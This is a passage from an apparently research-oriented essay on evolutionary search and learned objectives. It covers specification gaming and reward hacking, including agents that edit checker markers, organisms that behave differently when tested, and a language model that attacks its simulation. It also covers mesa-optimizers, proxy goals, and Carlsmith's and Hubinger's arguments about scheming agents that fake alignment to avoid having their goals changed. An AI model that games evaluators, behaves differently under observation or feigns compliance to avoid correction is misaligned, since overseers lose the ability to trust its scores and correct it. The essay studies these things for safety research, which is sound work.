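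The theorem describes where the agent ends up, so it doesn't rule out real gains along the way. An agent that starts at 0.4 has a true loss of 0.081. As it moves towards 0.7, its real performance improves until it reaches the correct value of 0.6 and then gets worse, while its measured performance improves throughout. Stopping early would help, but only someone who could measure the true loss would know when to stop.

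Lo and Zhao also show how selection on real outcomes can correct the error. Their population includes a lineage that already behaves correctly. With the numbers above, this lineage has a growth advantage of 0.023 per generation, so if it starts as one individual in 10,000, it takes roughly 400 generations to reach half the population. A smaller error does less damage but lasts much longer. With a target of 0.61, the loss would be only 0.0002 per generation, but the same correction would take about 44,000 generations. The correction depends on having a correct lineage and on real outcomes affecting reproduction, so it doesn't occur in a search that selects only on the evaluator's score.

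### Remedies and how well they work

The most common remedy is to make the verifier stricter. When Georgiev and colleagues searched for sets of points without certain polygons, they gave a score of negative infinity to any set with two points too close together. For a problem about points and lines, they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes, which closed the loophole created by rounding errors but also excluded some valid arrangements.

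The researchers had mixed results with a game in which programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function. The programs could send simple questions to a cheap language model that had access to the function, and successful programs evolved questions that made it reveal the formula. The researchers then limited the model to answering "yes" or "no". This seemed to work better, and the evolved programs beat versions with no access to language models. But the cheap model often gave wrong answers, so the programs were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

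Looking for loopholes before the search starts also helps. The AlphaEvolve team built a critique agent that checks each new experiment for known types of exploit. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that the agent was effective at identifying common exploits, but that new ones still often emerged during the search. The 11 mathematicians in the study usually ran a short experiment, looked for exploits, corrected the setup and started again.

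Other remedies protect the evaluator from the candidates. Zhang and colleagues hid their checking code from the agents, and found that exploits were more frequent when they didn't. The agent that removed the markers got past this protection because the markers were in code it could edit. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that improve the code around a language model, keeps the scoring programs where the evolving system can't change them. This prevents tampering, but not every exploit. Models with web access may look up the benchmark's answers, and its designers couldn't turn off web search because some tasks require it. They added a safeguard against looking up answers, and then had to deal with attempts to evade it.

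Held-out tests, which play no part in selection, can reveal exploits that the main score misses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to search about 2,500 designs for probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The researchers ran a small search, investigated why held-out scores lagged behind the optimized ones, and fixed the setup before a larger run. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* also compares optimized and held-out scores, across thousands of attempts at code optimization. Held-out tests become less useful with repeated use, because each time people change the search in response to a held-out result, that result influences what gets selected.

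Several groups also inspect how candidates earn their scores. In Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a second AI agent reads the code of every candidate that passes evaluation. Candidates it flags as exploits can't become parents, so they can't take over the population with inflated scores. But this agent then becomes part of the selection process too, and the exploits it misses stay in the population, as did the organisms that Ofria's test missed.

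People can catch faults that nobody thought to penalize in the score. In one older anecdote, a search for underground rock layouts found some that scored very well on a standard measure in geology, but an expert rejected them as physically absurd. Reviewing every program is difficult at the scale of AlphaEvolve, where one run can generate tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long, so users mostly inspect the best ones with the help of pictures and summaries. In interactive evolution, people choose which candidates become parents, but Lehman notes that they tire quickly, so researchers need many participants or a model that predicts their choices.

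These remedies have often made a particular search usable. GenProg, for example, produced working repairs after its users corrected the scores or prohibited certain behaviour. But none of these remedies guarantees that the next high score will be genuine.

### Surviving mutation

Even with a perfect score, a search can favour candidates for traits that the score doesn't measure. One such trait is the ability to survive mutation, which let forager Q's descendants displace forager P's in the first section's example.

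Suppose genotype A produces 10 copies per generation and B produces 6. The number of mutations per copy varies randomly around an average of U. A share *s* of possible mutations is harmless, and any other mutation prevents the copy from reproducing. The chance that a copy avoids all harmful mutations is e^(−U(1−s)). Multiplying this by the number of copies gives the average number of offspring that can reproduce.

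| Genotype | Copies | Harmless mutations | Working offspring at U = 0.5 | Working offspring at U = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, on a high, narrow peak | 10 | 20% | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| B, on a lower, broad peak | 6 | 70% | 5.2 | 3.3 |

At the lower mutation rate, A outcompetes B. At the higher rate, B starts with equal numbers and outnumbers A by about 130 to 1 after ten generations. The advantage switches from A to B at roughly one mutation per copy, even though their scores are unchanged and A still makes more copies than B.

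Wilke and colleagues demonstrated this in 2001 with self-copying programs and called it "survival of the flattest". They started with 40 ancestors and evolved two populations from each, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. They then had the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower program won once the mutation rate was high enough.

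The effect is weaker when an algorithm keeps its best candidates unchanged, because a fragile candidate can then survive without any working children. Archives like the Darwin Gödel Machine's offer similar protection. But the search can still build on a candidate only if its descendants work.

Evolution strategies have a similar bias, because they maximize the average score of noisy copies. Suppose the fitness function depends on a single weight and has two bell-shaped hills, one with height 10 and width 0.1, and the other with height 6 and width 1. With noise of size σ, the average score at the centre of a hill with height *h* and width *w* is h·w/√(w² + σ²). When σ is 0.02, the narrow hill averages 9.8 and the broad one 6.0. When σ is 0.5, they average 2.0 and 5.4, so the search favours the broad hill.

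This smoothing can help if the finished system will face small disturbances similar to the noise, but it can also favour a poor central candidate. Suppose every weight setting scores 6 except those in a pit 0.1 wide, which score 0. With σ at 0.5, a central candidate in the middle of the pit scores 0, but its noisy copies average about 5.5. Engineers who deploy the central candidate therefore need to test it without noise. They can also reduce the noise late in the search, but this gives up some of the robustness.

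### Programs that grow without improving

In genetic programming, programs often keep getting longer after their scores have stopped improving, which researchers call bloat. Part of the explanation is again protection from mutation. Suppose a program has ten working instructions and mutation changes one randomly chosen instruction in each child. Every mutation hits a working instruction. If the program also contains forty instructions that do nothing, only a fifth of mutations hit a working one. The two programs have the same score, but the longer one has more children that work.

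This advantage depends on how the algorithm mutates programs. If every instruction has its own fixed chance of changing, the ten working instructions are equally likely to change in both programs, so the extra code gives no protection.

Selection on fitness can make evolved programs grow longer without improving their scores, which is called bloat. In *Fitness Causes Bloat* (1997), Langdon and Poli compared runs with and without selection on fitness and found that the selection caused the growth. Once improvements become rare, most successful children score the same as their parents but are written differently. A program with a given behaviour can be written in many more long ways than short ones, so the population drifts towards longer programs.

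The usual correction is to limit program length or subtract a small penalty from the score for each instruction. If the penalty is too large, very short programs that do almost nothing can get the best scores.

### Tests that end too early

The length of a test also affects what evolves. Wu and colleagues studied this in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018), using searches for a learning algorithm's step size. A small step size quickly reduces the random jitter in a network's weights, which lowers the loss right away. But it slows progress in directions where the loss changes only gradually, and most of the eventual improvement may lie there.

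Suppose the loss starts at 4.5, with 0.5 from jitter and 4 from slow directions. A large step leaves the jitter at 0.5 but reduces the slow part by about 2% per update. A step one tenth the size soon removes most of the jitter but reduces the slow part by only 0.2% per update.

| Updates before scoring | Loss with the large step | Loss with the small step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 3.30 |

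A search that scores candidates after one update selects the small step, even though it is three times worse after a hundred updates. Running more candidates or generations would only make the search select the small step more reliably.

The simplest correction is to score candidates at the end of a full training run, as in the training of VeLO, but the search then takes a lot of compute.

In 2021 Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein proposed persistent evolution strategies, a correction that takes less computation. The method splits a training run into short segments and updates the optimizer after each one. An ordinary evolution strategy would link the loss in a segment only to the noise added during that segment, and so miss the delayed effects of earlier changes. The persistent version links the loss to the sum of all the noise added since the run began. This removes the bias from cutting the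 run into segments, but the estimates get noisier as the sum grows.

### Does an exploit reveal a goal?

When a candidate exploits the score by doing well without achieving what people wanted, the score is faulty, but the candidate need not have an internal objective, let alone the objective of a high score. The program that GenProg "repaired" returns an empty list whatever numbers it receives, without comparing options or predicting results. GenProg's search, which runs outside the program, selected it because it passed the tests.

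Ofria's organisms behaved differently when he was testing them. This makes them look more strategic, but a simple rule that stops an organism copying itself when certain inputs arrive would have the same effect. His filter deleted fast-copying organisms without such a rule and kept those with one, so the behavior could evolve without any organism representing the test or its consequences.

When an evolutionary search uses a language model, it matters whether the model or the evolved program did the planning. In the guard puzzle, the model writing AlphaEvolve's edits proposed to "attack the framework of the simulation itself", which is evidence of planning by that model. The evolved program only sends the guards fixed text and opens a door according to their replies.

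Some language models plan their exploits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, reviews recent cases in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) and finds many that look deliberate. It cites an analysis by Thaman in which 72% of exploits came with explicit reasoning in the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. Such reasoning is much better evidence of an internal objective than the exploit alone. But it may not show whether the model was working towards a high score, a finished task or a satisfied user, since one exploit could serve all three.

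A better test is to close the loophole and see what the candidate does next. If food and poison come in random order, a network that only reverses its last reward will be right about half the time, and more experience won't help it. A candidate that works towards reward should start looking for other ways to get it, including ways none of its ancestors used.

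## Why would selection favour an optimizer whose goal is not the fitness function?

Selection acts only on scores, so an internal objective that differs from the fitness function can survive if it produces the same behaviour and therefore the same score. Such an objective can also produce higher scores, because the fitness function is often a poor target for a limited learner.

### When an optimizer is worth having

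A candidate has an internal objective only if it is an optimizer, and many tasks don't require an optimizer. A short list of rules is enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so searching through possible moves wouldn't make a player any better. Hubinger and colleagues expect selection to favour optimizers when a task comes in many versions that each need a different response.

They express this in a simple model. The outer loop has P bits of selection to spend, where one bit halves the set of possible candidates. It can spend f(x) of them on building an optimizer that contributes x bits of its own whenever it runs. The remaining bits go into tuning fixed habits, and the outer loop has to divide them among the N versions of the task. The total applied to each version is

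(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². These numbers are only an illustration.

| Versions of the task (N) | Best x | Bits per version with that optimizer | Bits per version with habits alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 20 | 10 | 55 | 50 |
| 60 | 30 | 31.7 | 16.7 |

The inner search is hardly worth building when there are two versions, but with sixty it accounts for nearly all of the performance. Najarro and Risi's robots fit this pattern, since the fixed gait performed better on the intact body and the learning rule coped better with a new injury.

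An optimizer can also be shorter than the habits it replaces. For example, a general path-finding routine is shorter than a list of every turn through one long maze. A search that penalizes length, as genetic programming often does to limit bloat, might therefore produce a program that can solve any maze, even if the evaluator only used one. Biological evolution has a similar bias towards compact solutions, because a short genome has to specify a large brain. A penalty on running time favours habits instead, because following a habit is faster than searching.

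Selection may still fail to find an optimizer that would score well. Half of a planning routine may be no better than none, so a search that moves by small improvements can get stuck before it reaches a complete one. Hubinger and colleagues offered all of this as theory, without experiments, and expected it to apply mainly to systems more advanced than those of 2019.

### Different goals with the same score

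In the first section's example, a forager that sought red things scored as well as one that sought food, because all the food was red. Better information about the world would not always break such a tie. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent with a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. Nothing else turns on the lamp, and fitness depends only on whether the lamp is lit. The delay makes it clear that the score comes from the lamp, not the button. But an agent that wants to press the button and an agent that wants light will both press it as often as they can, so selection can't favour one over the other.

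Many objectives usually fit the behaviour that scored well, but few of them match the fitness function in every situation. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that most optimizers that do well in such a search will have a proxy objective. The number of possible proxies seems to me weak support for that conclusion on its own, because a search doesn't pick goals at random and reaches some far more easily than others. The argument holds only if proxies are also at least as easy to reach as the fitness function, and whether they are depends on the factors described below.

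More varied environments can break the ties. For every objective that is easier to reach than the right one, the search has to include a situation in which pursuing that objective lowers the score. If ease of reaching an objective depends only on its length, an objective 10 bits long has 1,023 shorter alternatives, and one 20 bits long has over a million. One situation can rule out many alternatives, so the search doesn't need a million situations, but together they must rule out all the alternatives, including those nobody has thought of.

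### A cheaper goal can win

An agent can also score higher on the fitness function by pursuing a suitable proxy than by pursuing fitness itself, because the proxy saves it work. An agent that cared only about its final score would have to work out how each choice affects that score. With a suitable proxy, the outer loop has already done this calculation, and the agent can put its effort into planning.

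In this example with illustrative numbers, a forager repeatedly chooses between items, and the right item gives it 10 units of food. A proxy-seeker always takes the red item. If red marks the right item with probability p, the proxy-seeker gets 10p units on average. A fitness-calculator works out which item will add most to its score and is always right, but the calculation uses c units of food, so it gets 10 − c. Here, c is 2.

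| How often red is right (p) | Proxy-seeker earns | Fitness-calculator earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 8 |

Selection favours the proxy whenever p is above 1 − c/10. If the number of offspring is proportional to food and p = 0.9, proxy-seekers grow from 1% of the population to half of it in about 39 generations.

A few bad environments during the search don't change the result. Suppose red is right 90% of the time in most lives and 30% of the time in the rest. The proxy-seeker still earns more on average as long as fewer than one life in six is bad.

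If p then falls to 0.3 everywhere, selection can reverse the outcome quickly. Fitness-calculators now have 8 offspring for every 3 that proxy-seekers have, so even if only one forager in 10,000 is a calculator, they reach half the population in about ten generations. But this can happen only if some calculators have survived and the search is still running. If people stopped the search while red was reliable and put the winning forager to use, that forager would keep choosing red.

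The example also overstates the calculator's earnings by assuming that it never makes mistakes. If it chose correctly only 95% of the time, it would earn 7.5.

Storing a goal also takes resources. Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a goal such as passing on one's genes requires a mind that can represent genes, while bodily damage is much easier to represent. Hubinger and colleagues add that an animal's senses tell it directly about pain and food but not about DNA. An animal with the goal of passing on its DNA would therefore have needed a built-in model of inheritance, which takes up space in the genome.

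A proxy goal may also evolve first because it requires less knowledge. A forager whose goal is to reach red things needs to predict which movements lead to them. One whose goal is a high score needs that ability too, and must also know how red things affect the score. Knowing how red things affect the score is useless without the ability to reach them, so a search that adds one working part at a time will tend to produce the proxy goal before the goal of a high score. The search may later produce a forager that pursues the score itself, but only if this improves the score enough to make the extra machinery worthwhile.

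Limiting computation can both help and hinder attempts to prevent proxy goals. A penalty on running time makes an optimizer less likely to evolve, but if one does evolve, the same penalty favours a quick proxy over a slow calculation of fitness.

### Fitness that arrives too late

Many evolutionary searches score a candidate only at the end of its life. The outer loop can use that score to choose parents, but it comes too late for the candidate to learn from, so an inner loop needs some signal that arrives earlier.

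Suppose a learner must make ten choices in a row, each with four options, and gets a reward only if all ten are right. Random guessing succeeds about once in a million attempts. If each correct choice earned its own reward, and the learner remembered the choices that worked, it would need about 40 guesses.

Carlsmith gives the example of Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player must make a long series of correct moves to find keys and leave a level. Agents rarely complete the whole series by chance, so they learn very little from a reward for leaving. They do better with an added reward for encountering things they can't predict well, which works like curiosity.

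A reward of this kind needs careful design. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, describe an early proposal by Schmidhuber to reward a learner for improving its predictions rather than for making correct ones. A learner rewarded for correct predictions could stay in an empty room, where nothing surprises it, while one rewarded for improvement has to move on to keep earning reward once it has nothing left to learn there.

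### The best reward for a limited learner

In 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gave these ideas a mathematical form. They took a fixed learner, which adapts its behaviour to earn as much reward as it can, and asked which reward function would give it the highest fitness:

best r = arg max E[F(h)], over every reward function r in the set R

Here h is the complete history of one life, in which the learner uses r to adapt to its environment, and F is the fitness function that scores h. E is the average over the environments the learner might meet and over chance events during its life. The outer loop searches for r, and the inner loop works to maximize r.

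The set R has to include the fitness-based reward, which scores the learner on exactly what the fitness function counts. The best reward function in R therefore gives the learner at least as much fitness, on average, as rewarding fitness directly.

This is true almost by definition, but only on average over the chosen environments, so the best reward can still do worse in one of them or in a new one. It also assumes that the search finds the best reward, which a real evolutionary search may not. Even the best reward may only match the fitness function, and only experiments can show whether some other reward does strictly better.

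#### Two boxes of food

The first experiment used a grid of 6 by 6 squares that walls with gaps divided into four rooms. Boxes stood in two of the four corners, which gives six possible layouts. A closed box always contained food. When the agent opened it, the box stayed half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat during that step or the food escaped. An open box had a 10% chance of closing on each later step. Fitness was the number of meals in a life of 10,000 steps.

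The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that stores an estimate of the future reward to expect from each action in each situation. Singh and colleagues searched almost exhaustively through a coarse grid of about 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes but not on its location. They averaged the results over 200 sampled environments. The table gives the rewards they found.

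| Situation | Best reward | Best fitness-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, one box half-open and the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box half-open and the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box open | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |

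The best reward function rewarded a hungry agent for opening a box, although opening a box adds nothing to fitness unless the agent then eats. It also gave a larger reward for eating when both boxes were open, which encouraged the agent to run back and forth between them. This was a good strategy because an open box took ten steps on average to close, and the trip usually took fewer. Under the best fitness-based reward function, the agent mostly waited beside one box.

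In a second version of the experiment, each life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. The best reward function again favoured half-open boxes, this time by penalizing them less than other states in which the agent was hungry. The agent therefore practised opening boxes before this brought any fitness, and could use the skill as soon as food appeared.

The proxy could also be too strong. Some reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents ate less.

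Picking the highest of 54,000 noisy averages may exaggerate the winner's lead somewhat, and the 200 environments came from only six layouts. But the gap in a second experiment was far too large to explain this way.

#### A worm that the agent can't see

This time the agent was on a 3 by 3 grid with three dead-end corridors, one of which had a worm at its end. The agent could detect the worm only when standing on the same square. When it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent learned a model of the grid and planned with it, but it treated its current observation as all the information it needed, so it couldn't take into account which corridors it had already checked.

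Singh and colleagues let the reward combine eating and novelty. They measured novelty as 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. Novelty is 0 if the agent last did this one step ago and 0.9 if it last did so ten steps ago.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
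| None, so the agent moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded directly for fitness did much worse than one given no goal. Its model predicted food in places where it had eaten before, so it got stuck. The best reward put nearly seven times as much weight on novelty as on food, and the agent trained with it ate more than 370 times as much as the one rewarded for fitness. It searched the corridors systematically because it was rewarded for doing things it hadn't done recently.

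#### Why the proxy helps

In both experiments the proxy made up for a limitation of the learner. In the first, the agent's life was too short for it to learn the best behaviour from meals alone, and in the second, its model of the world was wrong. Singh and colleagues accept that a simple fitness-based reward would eventually lead a learner to the best behaviour if it had enough time, an unchanging environment and a learning method certain to find that behaviour. Sorg, Singh and Lewis pursued the same idea in a companion paper, *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010). If this explanation is right, a forager that remembered which corridors it had checked would have much less need for a novelty reward.

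These rewards differ from the shaping rewards that engineers sometimes add to speed up learning, which leave the best behaviour unchanged and lose their influence as the agent learns. The novelty reward had to be permanent, and it changed which behaviour counted as best, so the agent's objective was different from the fitness function.

The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, quoted by Singh and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion about evolved preferences in 2006. They argued that an agent with a complete understanding of the world would do best if it simply maximized its expected number of descendants. An agent without that understanding does better if it values steps along the way, such as eating, for their own sake.

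Their argument also implies that a preference that corrects for a false belief can become harmful once the belief is accurate. Suppose a certain food adds 0.10 expected descendants, but the effort of getting it subtracts 0.06. An agent that cares only about descendants, but wrongly believes that the food adds 0.04, will refuse it. If evolution adds a liking for the food worth 0.03, the agent values it at 0.07 and correctly eats it. If the agent then learns the true benefit but keeps the liking, it values the food at 0.13. It will now eat the food even when the effort subtracts 0.12, losing 0.02 expected descendants each time.

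### Four kinds of misaligned objective

Hubinger and colleagues describe several ways an optimizer can score well during the search while pursuing something other than the fitness function. In the table, the fitness function rewards a robot for a clean floor. The examples are theirs, except the one for the approximate kind.

| Kind | What the robot wants | Why it cleans during the search | What could go wrong later |
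|---|---|---|---|
| Side-effect | To sweep dusty floors as often as possible | Sweeping leaves the floor clean | It scatters the dust so that it can sweep again |
| Instrumental | Dust inside its vacuum cleaner | The floor is the easiest place to find dust | It vacuums the soil out of a plant pot |
| Approximate | A clean floor, as well as its network can represent one | The approximation is usually close enough | It damages a patterned floor that it mistakes for a dirty one |
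| Suboptimality | As little stuff in existence as possible | It wrongly believes that cleaning destroys the dirt | It stops cleaning when it learns the truth |

Suppose a robot is scored on how clean the floor is. If its objective is to sweep, a clean floor is a side effect of pursuing that objective. If its objective is a full vacuum cleaner, cleaning the floor is instrumental, because it fills the vacuum cleaner. The two cases can also combine, when some third thing promotes both the objective and the score.

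Lehman's cleaning robot also made messes, but its fitness function was faulty because it rewarded the robot for each mess it cleaned. Here the fitness function is correct, and a stricter evaluator would catch the problem only if the robot had a chance to scatter dust during the search.

The suboptimality case is different because the agent's behaviour can go wrong just because it learns more, even if the world doesn't change. The same can happen in the economists' food example, and with an agent that knows one harmless way to reach its objective during the search and later thinks of a harmful one.

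### An agent that understands the fitness function

The case for proxies gets weaker as agents become more capable. In the foraging illustration, a faster thinker might use 0.5 units on calculating instead of 2. That would leave it with 9.5 units, more than a proxy-seeker whose cue is right 90% of the time. An agent that already knows a lot about the world also needs little extra machinery to represent the fitness function. Carlsmith accepts that the best performers may be the agents that value the selection criteria intrinsically, especially once they can understand those criteria.

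*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives one argument for expecting this. Carlsmith compares two equally intelligent people who will spend a million years stacking bricks. One wants the payment at the end, which he'll spend on something he loves. The other loves stacking bricks. Carlsmith would bet that the second stacks better, because someone who enjoys a task may develop tastes and habits suited to it. He calls the argument speculative and gives it little weight. People often work very well for money, and humans have trouble staying committed to distant goals in ways that an artificial agent might not.

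A capable agent's high score still doesn't show which goal the agent has. Carlsmith considers an AI that earns reward for collecting gold coins. Its goal might be to get gold coins, or to get the reward itself. Its goal might also be to get anything made of gold, and it takes coins because it has never met another gold object. Or it might have an unrelated goal and collect coins because a high score will help it achieve that goal later. Carlsmith calls an agent a "schemer" if it seeks a high score to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. All of these agents would score equally well as long as coins were the only gold objects around.

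Hubinger and colleagues use a small example to show why an agent might pursue a high score as a means to a different goal. A robot has five attempts to reach a corner of a grid. The fitness function rewards reaching corner A, but the robot wants to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B on either of the first two attempts, its makers will change its goal to reaching A. A robot that goes straight to B therefore gets there only once and spends the other four attempts going to A. If it goes to A on the first two attempts, it keeps its original goal and can reach B on the remaining three.

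"Risks from Learned Optimization" lists three conditions for this kind of deception. The agent's objective has to extend beyond the point where its makers might alter it. The agent has to know that it is under selection and have some idea of what the selection favours. It also has to expect the threat of being altered to end. The foragers and box-openers of the earlier experiments met none of these conditions, and a system with a very short-term objective would fail the first.

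I think the strategy would be less reliable under evolutionary search than in this example. An evolutionary algorithm usually drops low-scoring agents and mutates the offspring of high-scoring ones, so a perfect score doesn't prevent an agent's objective from changing in its descendants. If many objectives lead an agent to seek a high score, a mutation that swaps one for another doesn't lower the score, and the objective can drift from generation to generation. An algorithm that keeps its best candidates unchanged would remove this obstacle to the strategy.

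A schemer, which seeks a high score as a means to its own goal, also has to do extra reasoning. Carlsmith imagines a network that can perform at most 10,000 sequential steps of reasoning per input. If it needs ten of them to conclude that a high score serves its goal, that conclusion takes about 0.1% of its computation. A schemer's goal might be simpler, but he estimates that this would save at most about 0.0001% of the network's parameters. He therefore guesses that the extra reasoning outweighs the saving. He also warns that both effects may be too small to influence training, and a noisy evaluator would often miss a difference of 0.1%.

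On the other side, many different long-term goals would give an agent a reason to seek a high score, while the goals that match the fitness function directly are much more specific. Weighing these considerations, Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a capable, goal-directed AI that understands its situation. His estimate is for systems trained by ordinary gradient descent. He also imagines human evolution continuing for a very long time now that people understand it, and is unsure whether people would come to value reproductive fitness for itself, value something close to it such as having many children, or pursue it as a means to power.

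Researchers could identify some of these agents by openly changing the fitness function to count silver coins instead of gold. An agent that wanted gold coins would keep collecting them and its score would fall, while one that wanted a high score would switch to silver. An agent that wanted a high score only as a means to another goal would also switch, for as long as it thought it needed the score. To tell the last two apart, researchers would have to give the agent what looks like a safe chance to abandon the score, or find the part of its network that ranks outcomes.

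## What goals have agents evolved in simulations?

In the boxes experiment, an outside search tried thousands of reward functions and picked the best. In other simulations, reward functions evolve within the population. Agents inherit what they find rewarding, learn to get it during their lives, and pass it on with small mutations if they reproduce. Researchers can see which goals selection produces, how closely those goals follow fitness, and what happens to them over many generations.

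### Inherited goals in a world of plants and predators

Animals in nature get very little feedback on their behaviour, and the only unarguable sign of failure is their own death. In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) proposed that evolution could overcome this lack of feedback by giving animals goals as well as behaviours, and built a simulation to test the idea.

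Each of their agents has two small neural networks. The action network turns what the agent senses into a step in one of four directions. The evaluation network turns the same information into a number that rates the agent's situation. Genes set the evaluation network for life but set only the starting weights of the action network. After each step, the agent compares its new rating with the previous one. If the rating rose, the agent becomes more likely to make the same move in similar situations, and if it fell, less likely.

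Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt this simulation and published the code. Their agents sense a plant as a signal that grows from 0.5 at four squares away to 1 on an adjacent square. Moving from three squares away to two raises the signal from 0.67 to 0.83. This step raises the agent's rating if it inherited a positive weight on the signal, so it learns to approach plants, but if a mutation has made the weight negative, the rating falls and the agent learns to avoid its food. A positive weight on the plant signal isn't enough, because a plant disappears when the agent eats it, and the rating would drop after every meal. A workable goal also needs a positive weight on the agent's energy level, which is another input.

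This world has no explicit fitness function, so selection acts only through survival and reproduction. Agents have to eat before their energy runs out. They can hide in trees, and they take damage from carnivores and from collisions with walls. An agent with enough energy reproduces, either by copying its genes with mutations or by combining them with a neighbour's. The weights of both networks can vary.

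Ackley and Littman compared versions of the simulation by how long their populations survived. Mitchell and Forrest (1993) report in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* that populations that both learned and evolved lasted longest, those that only learned came close behind, and those that only evolved did far worse. Ackley and Littman's paper reported no statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran each version 4,000 times, stopping any population still alive after 2,000 steps.

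| Version | Average survival of the population (steps) |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The rerun ranked the three main versions in the same order as the original, but it makes evolved goals look less important. Adding evolution to learning lengthened survival by only about 6%. Agents that only learned had no evolved goals, but they still outlasted agents with fixed weights by about 110 steps. The 2,000-step limit hides some of the benefit of evolution, since it cut off 479 trials with both processes and 347 with learning only. It also leaves evolution little time to work.

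Changing how the agents represent their behaviour made a bigger difference. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced each network with two soft if-then rules, which a learner can adjust gradually. These agents survived for 1,277 steps with both learning and evolution. With learning alone they survived for 1,149 steps, longer than the neural agents did with both.

### When good instincts hide a bad goal

The inherited goals changed during Ackley and Littman's longer runs. In the early generations, the genes that made an agent value being near food differed little across the population, while the genes for its initial behaviour varied more. Mitchell and Forrest explain that agents at this stage had to learn to approach food, and couldn't do so without the right goal. Later, agents were born approaching food, so the behaviour genes became uniform and the goal genes began to vary. This is a version of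 the Baldwin effect, in which inherited behaviour takes over from learning.

Ackley and Littman also found an effect they called shielding, in which a well-adapted action network protects a badly adapted evaluation network from selection. Suppose an agent is born with an instinct to approach food, but a mutation makes it rate being near food as bad. If it learns slowly and usually dies young, its instincts will keep it fed for its whole life. It will leave as many offspring as a neighbour with a sound goal, so selection won't remove the mutation. The bad goal would start to matter if agents began to live longer or learn faster, because they would have time to unlearn their instincts.

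They let one population run far past the usual time limit and linked its eventual extinction to shielding, but a single case can't show how often this happens. Mitchell and Forrest also caution that nobody had fully analysed the shift from learned to inherited behaviour or measured its strength. The 2026 rerun doesn't settle the matter, since the original effects appeared in runs of more than three million steps.

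Unlike the proxy objectives in the previous section, which spread because they helped a limited learner, a shielded goal can spread without helping at all, because selection barely acts on it. Watching an agent with a shielded goal in its usual environment would reveal its instincts but very little about its goal.

### How closely do evolved rewards follow fitness?

Ackley and Littman's agents could sense their own health and energy, which largely determined whether they survived, so a good evaluation network was fairly easy to evolve. Batali and Grundy's *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (1996) removed these signals. Its worlds have only sixteen numbered states and four actions, and an agent sees its current state's number in binary. The agent can't tell in advance which features of that number affect its fitness.

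In the small-world environment, the states form a ring, and every action moves the agent one, two or three places forward. Every fourth state adds a point of fitness when the agent lands on it, the state just after it subtracts a point, and the others are neutral. The task is difficult because the distance an action moves the agent depends on where it starts. In count-flip, each action flips one digit of the state's number, and fitness depends on how many ones the number contains. In mod-inc, each action adds between 0 and 3 to the number, and fitness depends on the remainder after dividing by three.

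Selection favoured agents that collected more fitness during their lives. Weights could vary in both the network that chose actions and the reward network that trained it. Batali and Grundy then measured the correlation between the evolved reward for each state and the fitness that state provided. The table gives results after 200 generations for agents that interacted with their world 100 times.

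| World | Average fitness without learning | Average fitness with learning | Correlation of evolved reward with fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| count-flip | 0.69 | 0.60 | about 0.25 |
| mod-inc | 0.45 | 0.46 | about 0.4 |
| small-world | 0.44 | 0.58 | just over 0.7 |

Even the best match, a correlation of 0.7, means the evolved reward accounts for only about half of the variation in fitness between states. That was still enough to make learning worthwhile in small-world, where it was fairly easy to tell which states were good and to learn where each action led, but hard to inherit the right action for every state. Evolution could therefore supply the goal, and agents could learn how to reach it. In count-flip the right actions were easy to inherit, so time spent learning was mostly wasted.

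Batali and Grundy found that some of the mismatch between the evolved rewards and fitness was useful. The rewards were systematically distorted in ways that exploited regularities in the world, made its important features easier to learn, or encoded a good strategy. They also found that learning can help even when the reward matches fitness quite poorly.

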